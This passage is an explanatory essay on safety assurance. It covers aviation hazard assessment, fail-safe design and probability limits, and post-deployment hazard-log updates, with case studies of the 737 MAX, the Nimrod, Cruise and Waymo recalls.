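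Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the concern is natural. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that reviewers are usually brought in only periodically and mostly towards the end. They therefore want the search for defeaters to continue throughout development, and suggest that a separate team write a *countercase* arguing that the system is unsafe. This team has an easier job than the one writing the safety case, because it needs only one strong defeater.

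This is a good answer if the people looking for defeaters want to find them. But a team can fill its records with objections that are easy to dismiss, which makes the safety case look well tested. *Defeater Cards* warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A countercase team may not try very hard if it reports to the manager responsible for the release date. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby described countercases as a novel idea that had yet to be evaluated in use.

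Field data are harder to dismiss, because the count of 27 missed pedestrians doesn't depend on what the team believed beforehand. But the developer chooses what to count and where to set the threshold. If the team had raised the threshold from 18 to 30 in September, October's count would not have breached it. An independent assessor can catch this without being an expert on cameras by asking for the history of each threshold and the reason for every change.

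## Aviation: starting from effects and assuming that parts will fail

Monitoring in service is a poor first defence for an airliner, because the first sign of an unlisted failure may be a crash that kills everyone on board. Manufacturers therefore have to show before certification that the airplane can survive failures whose causes nobody has listed. They do this mainly by listing harmful effects instead of causes, and by assuming that any single part can fail.

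### A list of effects

In a *functional hazard assessment*, engineers list the airplane's functions, such as controlling pitch or slowing down after landing, and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. They consider the effects on the airplane, its crew and other people, in different phases of flight and in bad weather. They record each harmful effect as a failure condition and give it a severity class.

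Thrust reversers, for example, redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the airplane on the runway. Four of the entries might look like this (the classes are illustrative):

| What goes wrong | Effect | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reverse thrust on a long, dry runway | The brakes stop the airplane over a slightly longer distance | Minor |
| Reverse thrust on one side only after landing | The airplane pulls to one side and the pilots must steer against it | Major |
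| A reverser moves while a mechanic is next to it | The mechanic is seriously injured | Hazardous |
| A reverser deploys in flight | The pilots lose control | Catastrophic |

A short circuit, a worn seal, a software error or a mechanic's mistake might each deploy a reverser in flight. The last row covers all of these causes and any that nobody has thought of. If the manufacturer replaces hydraulic actuators with electric motors, most of the causes change but the effect stays the same, so the row still applies.

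The list can be short even for a complicated system. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complex, but its failures are all false alerts, misleading information or missing predictions. A functional hazard assessment of the emergency brake in the first section would include "fails to brake for an obstacle". That entry would cover a failure caused by low sun even if no analyst had considered low sun.

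Combinations of failures make the list longer. The FAA warns that conditions classed as minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together. Engineers narrow down the combinations by looking for things that several functions share, such as a power supply.

### Severity classes and their limits

Rule 25.1309 sets a maximum probability for each of the three most serious classes. The table uses the numerical limits from the FAA circular and an invented fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total.

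| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Expected occurrences at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 60 per airplane |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 per airplane |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be reliable | 1 in 10 million | 6 in the whole fleet |
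| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion | 0.06 in the whole fleet |

A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit, and manufacturers don't have to calculate probabilities for minor conditions. The limits are approximate, so a calculated rate of three per billion hours can pass as "on the order of" one per billion.

The FAA does not accept a calculated rate of less than one per billion hours as proof of compliance if experience shows that the catastrophic condition can occur. It wants engineering judgement as well as numbers, partly because data on how often components fail are imprecise.

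### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the basis for this limit in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that about 10% of them came from the airplane's systems. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours.

Checking that target would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They instead assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

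(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

A draft rule from 2002, included in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis Harmonization and Technology Update* (1996), calls the figure of 100 "somewhat arbitrary". If every condition is exactly at its limit, the total risk depends on how many there are:

| Catastrophic failure conditions | Combined rate | Expected accidents in 60 million hours | Limit each would need to meet the original target |
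| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million hours | 0.6 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million hours | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million hours | 60 | 1 in 10 billion |

With 1,000 conditions, the airplane's systems alone would cause severe accidents as often as all causes together did when the British regulators made their estimate. Even with 100, the invented fleet could have six accidents on average, although each condition has only about a 6% chance of ever occurring. Real airplanes may do much better, because many conditions may occur far less often than the limit allows.

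The number of conditions also depends on how engineers divide them up. Suppose they split "loss of pitch control" into ten conditions, one for each phase of flight. If each new condition gets the full allowance, the permitted risk of losing pitch control is ten times as high for the same airplane.

According to the 2002 draft, the British regulators apparently also assumed that people could foresee every failure condition that contributed to the total. This assumption matters more than the exact number. If an airplane had 100 listed conditions, all at the limit, and one unlisted condition that caused a crash every million hours, the total crash rate would be 11 times the target, and the unlisted condition would account for 91% of it.

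The FAA says its limits are not accident-rate goals. It has kept the Concorde figures because airplanes designed with them and with fail-safe techniques have been acceptably safe in service.

### Assuming that any part will fail

Engineers often calculate the probability of a failure condition with a *fault tree*. They start with the effect, work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and combine the rates of those failures. Even when the effect is listed, an unlisted cause has no branch in the tree, so the calculated probability is too low.

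In some cases, the single-failure rule avoids the need to identify every cause of a failure. Manufacturers must assume that any one element or connection can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. If one jammed valve could deploy a thrust reverser in flight, the design is unacceptable even if the valve jams only once in a trillion hours. The manufacturer has to add protection, such as a separate lock, that works whether the valve jams because of ice, metal shavings or something nobody has considered.

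The idea is older than the probability limits. Early regulators required duplicate control cables in biplanes because they thought a single cable was too likely to fail. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, the previous version of the circular, told manufacturers to assume single failures "regardless of" their probability. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) put the ban on catastrophic single failures into the text of rule 25.1309.

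The 2024 rule also tightened the requirements for *latent failures*, which nobody notices when they happen. Suppose a thrust reverser has two locks and deploys only if both fail. One lock breaks unnoticed once per million hours, and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it is already broken is at most about 1 in 1,000, so the other lock can fail once per million hours without exceeding the one-in-a-billion limit. If mechanics inspect the first lock only every 10,000 hours, the risk of both locks failing is up to ten times higher. Under the rule, a manufacturer may rely on such a pair only if further protection is impractical, and the chance of the latent failure must generally be no more than 1 in 1,000.

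The single-failure rule has exceptions. Manufacturers can exclude a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that it simply would not occur, but they may not use a probability calculation to justify this. Other rules cover some failures, including engine parts that break through the engine's casing, because the FAA considered full compliance with 25.1309 impractical for them. Under one such rule, a single brake failure must not more than double the braked stopping distance. Because this limits the effect directly, the manufacturer doesn't have to analyse all the circumstances in which a brake might fail.

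### Designs that tolerate unknown causes

The single-failure rule is part of a broader approach called *fail-safe design*. The FAA lists 11 principles and says that designers usually need to combine at least two. Several of them can help with causes that nobody has listed:

| Principle | Example | What it can protect against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redundancy | A second hydraulic system | Anything that disables only one system |
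| Isolation | Hydraulic lines in different parts of the fuselage | Local damage, such as a small fire |
| Limits on the effect of a failure | A stop that restricts how far a control surface moves | Any command that would move it too far |
| Margins | Structure that can carry 1.5 times the highest expected load | Loads somewhat higher than anyone predicted |
| Error tolerance | Connectors that fit only the correct socket | Wrong connections, whatever the reason for the mistake |
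| Warnings and crew procedures | A low-pressure alert with a checklist | Any cause of low pressure that leaves the crew time to act |

The other principles are high-quality parts with limited service lives, proven reliability, parts that mechanics can check, and designs that direct the effects of a failure somewhere less dangerous.

Redundancy makes the largest difference to the calculated probabilities. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, gives the example of two components that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But if one in every 10,000 failures of a component has a cause that also disables the other, the chance of losing both doubles. If one failure in 100 has a shared cause, the chance is about 1 in a million, which is 100 times higher than if the failures were independent.

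An unlisted shared cause can therefore make a very low calculated probability meaningless. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators' reliance on redundancy leads to imperfect predictions for this kind of reason. The FAA addresses the problem partly by defining a single failure to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If a software error could stop two flight computers running the same software, the loss of both counts as a single failure.

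Manufacturers look for shared causes in three ways:

- In *zonal safety analysis*, engineers examine each area of the airplane for equipment that could damage its neighbours. A leaking pipe above two supposedly independent computers would be a problem.
- In *particular risk analysis*, they take events such as a bird strike, burst tyre or lightning strike and work out everything that each could damage at once.
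- In *common mode analysis*, they look for shared errors in design, manufacturing or maintenance, such as one mechanic making the same mistake on both engines.

These analyses can also reveal failures that engineers would not otherwise have foreseen. But particular risk analysis starts from a list of events that may be incomplete. A search by zone is somewhat easier to complete because the airplane has a limited number of zones, though engineers can still miss an interaction within one.

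Engineers can't feasibly list every way that each tiny element of a modern microchip can fail. The FAA allows them to compensate by assuming that every failure of the chip causes the dangerous effect. If a chip fails once per million hours, they assume that the dangerous effect occurs once per million hours, even if most failures would be harmless. This covers unlisted ways for the chip to fail, provided that the overall rate is right and includes them, but it doesn't cover errors in the design of a chip that works exactly as designed.

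### Design errors without a probability

Redundancy and failure rates are least useful for design errors. If a programmer enters the wrong altitude limit, every copy of the software has that limit from the first day. Inspecting or replacing the computer does not fix the error, which may cause no trouble for years and then affect every airplane that meets a particular condition.

Engineers may be able to test every possible behaviour of a simple system. For complex systems, the FAA says that such testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers can then use *development assurance*, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product.

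The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The functional hazard assessment shows how severe the effects of an error could be.
2. The manufacturer chooses how rigorous the development work must be, with the greatest rigour for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.
3. Engineers write down the requirements, including those for interactions between systems, and check that they are complete and correct.
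4. They verify that the design meets the requirements and that a fault in one part cannot spread.

Industry guidelines provide the details. ARP4754 covers aircraft and systems, DO-178 covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) further explains the current systems guideline.

Even the most rigorous development assurance is only evidence of careful work. It does not show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, and the manufacturer cannot test that directly before certification. The numerical limits apply only to hazards that the FAA calls "statistically controllable". A fault-tree calculation can therefore give a result of one in a billion for hardware failures while a design error makes the true rate much higher.

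The third step also depends on a complete list, this time of requirements. Independent reviewers may notice a missing requirement, especially if they have worked on similar airplanes. For a new kind of system, they have less experience to draw on.

### How much the accident record proves

Flying has become far safer since 1929. Downer reports in *Book Review* that there were 51 fatal commercial airplane accidents that year, or about one per million miles flown. At that rate, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

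The record is good evidence about the whole aviation system, including causes of accidents that nobody had listed, but weaker evidence for the analysis of airplane systems. If systems caused only about a tenth of severe accidents in the 1960s, eliminating them would have lowered the total by only about a tenth. Most of the improvement since then must have come from other sources, such as better training, weather forecasting or air traffic control. But airplanes have also gained many more critical systems. The limits were meant to stop those systems from making accidents more common, and the method looks more successful by that measure.

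Downer makes the stronger objection that tests and models cannot explain why jetliners are about as reliable as regulators predict, because nobody can know that the tests and models capture everything that matters in real use. *The Aviation Paradox* attributes this reliability to manufacturers learning from failures in service and changing their designs slowly enough for the lessons to stay relevant. A new airliner resembles earlier ones that have flown for many millions of hours, so it starts with many of their problems already fixed. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to build a comparable record. Downer's *Rational Accidents* concludes that aviation's methods are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people tend to believe.

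This is persuasive, but the fail-safe rules still matter. If a second pump keeps the airplane flying, engineers can learn from a broken pump that might otherwise have caused a crash. Fail-safe design and service experience probably depend on each other, so it is hard to say how safe a new technology would be with fail-safe design but no service experience.

Checking the prediction for a new type of airplane also takes years. Suppose 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year. By the zero-event formula, they would need to fly for ten years without a severe accident caused by their systems to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such accidents is below one per 10 million hours. Anyone who relies on the prediction before then is partly relying on the airplane's similarity to older ones.

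Trained crews contribute to the record too. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European regulator EASA, notes that even well-trained crews make errors, and that their performance is a significant factor in most accidents. But crews also handle failures that would otherwise become accidents. Because the record covers airplanes with pilots, it provides little evidence of how the same systems would perform without them.

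### Functions missing from the list

A list of effects is complete only if engineers have found every relevant function and every way it can go wrong. The FAA acknowledges that this takes experienced judgement and early discussion with the regulator. In a 2006 report, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, found that assessments of critical systems had left out certain structural failures and failures in how people and systems interact.

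Some hazards have little to do with what a piece of equipment is for. An engineer who considers only that an oxygen bottle supplies oxygen may list "no oxygen" and miss an explosion. A fire in the wiring of the passenger entertainment system is dangerous, even though losing the system is harmless. The FAA therefore also wants manufacturers to examine equipment for dangers such as fire, toxic gas and high pressure. This catches some hazards that a list of functions leaves out, but engineers have to complete the list of dangers too.

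A new function can also make an existing list of failures incomplete. If engineers let the brake controller operate the spoilers as well, a fault that used to affect only braking may reduce lift at the wrong moment. They have to assess the two functions together, even if the brakes have not changed.

The method covers only the conditions for which the manufacturer designs the airplane. Volcanic ash is foreseeable, but according to the FAA draft, airplanes with current technology cannot safely fly through it. The 2024 rule therefore replaced the phrase "any foreseeable operating condition" with a reference to the airplane's own operating and environmental conditions. Airlines then have to keep their airplanes away from ash.

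### Assumptions about pilots

Pilots can turn a dangerous malfunction into a minor one, so the severity class often depends on what engineers expect the crew to do. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is reasonable, the analysis can treat the crew's correct response as certain.

Suppose a malfunction pushes the nose down once per 100,000 hours, and pilots can correct it easily. Engineers class it as major, so this rate is acceptable. If one crew in 100 fails to respond in time, the malfunction causes a crash every 10 million hours. That is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic condition and equals the original allowance for all 100 conditions combined. Pilots would have to respond correctly at least 9,999 times out of 10,000 to keep the crash rate within the limit.

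The single-failure rule also won't cover a malfunction wrongly put in a lower class, because the rule applies only to catastrophic conditions. One faulty sensor may then be enough to cause the malfunction.

Starting from effects can make this mistake easier. An engineer may test how pilots respond to a nose-down movement without deciding what caused it, but the real cause may also set off several confusing alarms. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing left out such alarms when it tested pilots' responses to a new control function on the 737 MAX. A realistic test has to start from particular causes and include everything the pilots would see and hear.

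The 2024 circular calls for more evidence about pilots. Manufacturers should verify, in a simulator if necessary, that crews will recognise a warning and can respond in time. They should also consider what happens if crews respond late or not at all. If a late response would be catastrophic and pilots cannot be relied on to act sooner, the FAA wants the manufacturer to change the task or the system.

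## Updating the hazard log after deployment

An accident or near miss in service can reveal a hazard that was missing from the hazard log, or show that engineers rated a listed one too low. Correcting the log may take an afternoon, but the risk of a repeat stays the same until somebody changes the vehicle or restricts its use.

### From an event to a fix

In aviation, the work of keeping a certified airplane safe is called *continuing airworthiness*. The equivalent for driverless cars is field monitoring, followed by a recall if there is a safety defect. The steps are similar, but different people take them. In the US, they are roughly as follows:

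| Step | Airliners | Driverless cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | Crews and mechanics record the problem, and airlines and manufacturers report serious ones to the FAA | The developer's monitoring picks it up, or police, passengers or a school report it |
| Log entry | The manufacturer's safety engineers | The developer's safety engineers |
| New risk estimate | The manufacturer and the FAA | The developer, sometimes after questions from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator |
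| Decision | The FAA can order a change or ground the airplane | The developer can restrict or recall its cars, NHTSA can order a recall, and some states can withdraw permission to operate |
| Fix | Airlines modify the airplanes or change procedures | The developer updates the software |

The NTSB investigates in both industries but can only make recommendations. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to many of them.

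The new risk estimate is easy to neglect. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) argue that safety performance indicators can show which claim has failed without showing how much the risk has changed. They therefore link each measurement to a diagram that runs from the causes of a hazard, through the barriers against it, to the possible accident.

Their example is an airplane that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline. It may leave the side of the runway at most once per million taxi operations. One barrier switches off the neural network when the network goes wrong. Suppose (the figures are invented) that engineers expected this barrier to fail once in 1,000 attempts, but in service it has failed once in 100. The risk from neural network errors is then ten times the approved figure, even though no airplane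 has left the runway.

This approach can also catch what Denney and Pai call *practical drift*. An operator might let the neural network run slightly longer before switching it off, to get airplanes off the runway faster. Nothing bad happens, so the operator relaxes the limit again. A team that updates its hazard log only after incidents would have no reason to reopen the entry.

### The arithmetic of delay

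A simple formula gives the number of times a hazard will cause an event before the fix arrives:

expected events = fleet hours per day × events per hour × days until the fix

Take 3,000 vehicles that each drive 15 hours a day, and a hazard that causes one event per 100,000 hours. The fleet drives 45,000 hours a day, so a 30-day repair allows 13.5 events. With 30 vehicles, the figure is 0.135. The table varies the response:

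| Fleet and response | Expected events |
| --- | --- |
| 30 vehicles, complete fix after 30 days | 0.135 |
| 3,000 vehicles, complete fix after 30 days | 13.5 |
| 3,000 vehicles, taken out of the dangerous conditions after 2 days | 0.9 |
| 3,000 vehicles, fix after 30 days removes 80% of the risk, counted over 90 days | 18.9 |
| 20,000 vehicles, complete fix after 30 days | 90 |

A fleet of 30 cars would take 222 days on average to encounter the hazard for the first time, while a fleet of 3,000 would take about two. A developer could therefore run 30 cars for six months without encountering it, expand to 3,000, and encounter it several times in the first two weeks.

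Response time runs from when the hazard first appears, and the developer may not notice it at once. If the developer's monitoring catches only one event in five, five events will happen on average before anyone starts work on the hazard.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing's original hazard assessment, made before anyone died, listed unintended activation in normal flight, but with the wrong severity. Boeing rated it as major, two classes below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor. Boeing kept the rating after a redesign that let MCAS move the horizontal tail much further.

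On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Their logbook entry mentioned some of the warnings but not that they had to cut the power. The next morning, the same airplane malfunctioned in the same way with a different crew and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The loop failed at its first step because the people who could have grounded the airplane did not know how serious the earlier event was.

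Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for the malfunction to the flight manual, using a procedure that pilots were already supposed to know. In early December, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 further fatal accidents over the fleet's life if nothing changed. It relied on the new instructions to let the airplane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another MCAS malfunction, killing 157 people.

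Fifteen accidents over a fleet's life can mean a small risk over a few months. Suppose the fleet eventually has 4,800 airplanes, each flying for 30 years. Fifteen accidents would then be one per 9,600 airplane-years. About 300 airplanes flying for 132 days make 108 airplane-years, so the chance of another crash in that time would be about 1%.

The service record suggested a much higher risk. The MAX had been in service for only 17 months before the Lion Air crash, with a smaller fleet for most of that time. One crash in 17 months suggests at least 0.25 crashes in the next 132 days, or a 22% chance of one or more. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, and the new instructions may have helped. But the 1% figure depended on pilots nearly always responding correctly, and the Lion Air crash was a strong reason to doubt that they would.

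The Ethiopian crew cut the power but could not move the tail by hand at high speed. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. U.S. airlines could not carry passengers on it for 20 months. In that time, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate. The repair took far longer than the 132 days between the crashes, but the delay no longer put passengers at risk because the fleet was grounded.

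### The Nimrod's open entries

The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in September 2006. A fire broke out shortly after it refuelled in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct.

This hazard had built up through changes to the aircraft. The original design already put a hot duct close to fuel, a later modification added more hot ducting, and in-flight refuelling equipment created another way for fuel to escape. The entry for a fuel fire should have been reopened after each change. But the aircraft was old, and nobody wrote a full safety case for it until the early 2000s.

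BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared that safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified, meaning nobody had settled how serious or likely they were. For many of these, BAE recommended only further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had not made clear to its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified, and that the ministry's team then closed entries without an adequate basis. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

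In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on a Nimrod, which landed safely. The incident could have prompted engineers to look again at everything near those ducts, but it did not lead them to the danger that later destroyed another Nimrod.

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Thirty years without this kind of fire is weak evidence of safety when such a fire would kill everyone on board. By the zero-event formula, it shows with 95% confidence only that the fleet would average fewer than one such fire every ten years.

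An entry can reasonably stay open while a new finding is analysed, which may take time, but it needs an owner, a deadline and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes. A reasonable rule would be to treat an unclassified hazard as catastrophic until someone shows otherwise. Under that rule, the ministry would have had to restrict the Nimrod or finish the analysis, because 30% of the log was unclassified.

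### Cruise's first severe event

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. According to Koopman and Widen, it then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath.

Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision. The hazard was that the car pulled over without knowing where the pedestrian was. Cruise tried to present the crash as a freak event, but Koopman and Widen reply that moving off without first locating someone the car has just hit is highly problematic, however unusual the first impact was. An analyst who starts from effects, as analysts do in aviation, might have listed "car moves with a person underneath" without imagining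 that particular crash.

Cruise had its own recordings, so finding the hazard took hours at most. But it left out of its first reports to regulators that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and it later admitted filing a false report. California suspended its driverless permits 22 days after the collision, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so they would stay still after similar collisions.

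In the recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every 3.5 months to three years. A quick repair could therefore have prevented a second injury, but the first crash had already caused severe harm. The fix was never properly tested, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides.

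### Waymo and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends a stop sign from its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while the signs were still out.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, widely deployed in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software could now wrongly determine that the car was in the bus's way and move it to make room. The problem appeared only when the feature and the new prediction method worked together, and neither was an obvious hazard by itself.

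| Date | Event | Days since first known event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records a car passing a bus at low speed | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent software change | 38 |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 cars | 44–56 |
| 1 December | Police in Austin, Texas, issue their 20th citation of the school year | 70 |
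| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker's mistake | 112 |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin | 184 |
| 9 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked | 413 |

Detection worked fairly well. Waymo recorded the first event three days before the first related citation, and none of these events caused a collision. Waymo spent most of the 56 days finding the cause and deciding what to do. The software reached every car within 18 days of the committee's decision. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault between 25 September and 14 November, so each week of delay allowed one or two more.

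To reduce exposure in the meantime, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children use the buses, and on 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused because it believed the new software was good enough (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

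Later violations cast doubt on that. Waymo had assured the district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place, but five of the 19 violations Austin had counted by late November came after the letter, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November, but this can't explain the December citation. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that the count was 24 by mid-January.

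The January event had a different cause, which the November update could not have fixed. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove on. Koopman warns that a car that requests help because it is uncertain usually has no way to catch a wrong answer. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added the March event to the same investigation.

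There may have been other causes from the start. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, which was months before the faulty release. The release cannot explain any that happened before September. Waymo's recall covered one way the software caused violations, but any other cause would still endanger children. A hazard-log entry for "passes a stopped school bus" should therefore stay open after engineers fix one cause.

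It is still uncertain whether the cars are now reliable. NHTSA says most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin, though, 19 of the first 24 violations came before the end of November, so NHTSA is presumably counting other reports too. But Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

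Excluding about 75 days of summer holidays, roughly 155 days passed without a citation between late March and early November. By the zero-event formula, the current rate is below one every 52 days with 95% confidence, compared with about one every four days for the 12 citations in autumn 2025. The citation rate has therefore probably fallen by more than 90%. But it depends on cameras and police as well as on the cars. Koopman notes that Austin caught so many violations because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta relied on people who happened to see the violations.

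Human drivers are a poor standard here. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. Koopman's rough calculation suggests Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying this rule, though neither he nor Waymo has published a detailed comparison.

### Closed freeway lanes

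Waymo responded differently when its cars began entering freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix on two days in April 2026, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again.

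This time engineers changed the software to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction. The repair took about as long as the decision on the school-bus fix, but the restriction made another event much less likely in the meantime.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo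 soon stopped freeway driving nationwide.

At the rate seen in October and early November, another 37 days on freeways would have led to about ten more incidents. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars but was still working on the remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic. One car had followed an officer's directions but had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Both problems involve people temporarily overriding the normal rules of the road, as school buses do. Engineers may need to teach the cars something more general than how to handle each case. Koopman speculates that systems which learn driving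 as a whole from data are especially hard to correct in this way, because it is hard to tell which new training data will change an unwanted behaviour. Waymo's filings do not show whether he is right.

### When updating protects people

Updating the log works best when a hazard causes many mild events before a severe one. Waymo had dozens of warnings involving school buses, none with an injury. MCAS produced only one clear warning on a passenger flight, the day before the first crash. Developers can't control how many mild events a hazard causes first, but they can take the ones that occur seriously. Koopman argues that engineers should fix a potentially severe problem when they first see it, even if nobody was hurt.

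Someone also needs the authority to stop operation before the cause is clear. The developer has the best data, but it loses money and customers when it stops. Outside regulators may wait too long. Koopman and Widen write that NHTSA looks for a pattern of losses before it treats a behaviour or flaw as a safety defect, which is slow when the first loss may be fatal. Koopman suggests that states give driverless systems something like the penalty points human drivers get, and suspend their operation or narrow their operational design domain after repeated violations.

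If driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers, as Waymo's crash record suggests, taking them off the road could cause more injuries than it prevents. This is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow. Keeping the cars off the road for four hours each school day would remove at most 12% of the hours in a week, though these would include some of the busiest. According to NHTSA, when cars had trouble with flooded roads in 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers were still developing a full remedy.

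A restriction should end only when there is evidence that the fix works in cases the engineers did not use to design it. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Citations for the school-bus fault came about every four days, so 13 days without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, if exposure stayed the same. Showing a 90% reduction would take about 128 days without a citation. A developer that lifts a restriction after two weeks without a citation therefore has little evidence that the problem is gone, even though it has good evidence of some improvement.

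Fleet growth makes this harder. Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal. That is about 4.5 times its current fleet, so it would need to respond to each hazard about 4.5 times as fast to keep the number of events per hazard the same.

The early losses also have to be tolerable. Suppose one school-bus violation in 1,000 injures a child. The 13.5 events in the earlier example would then cause 0.0135 injuries on average, and a 30-day repair might be acceptable if the cars prevent many more injuries elsewhere. If each event were an airliner crash that killed 150 people, the crashes during the same delay would kill about 2,000 people, so aviation relies first on fail-safe design.

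## Machine-learning components in cars and aircraft

Engineers can repair a vehicle after an incident most easily when they can find the faulty part and change it without affecting anything else. This is often possible with conventional software but much harder with a *neural network*, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called *weights*, that a computer has adjusted until the program does well on a set of examples. Carmakers already use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and lane markings, and aircraft manufacturers have begun to propose them for tasks such as seeing in poor visibility.

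### What changes when behaviour comes from data

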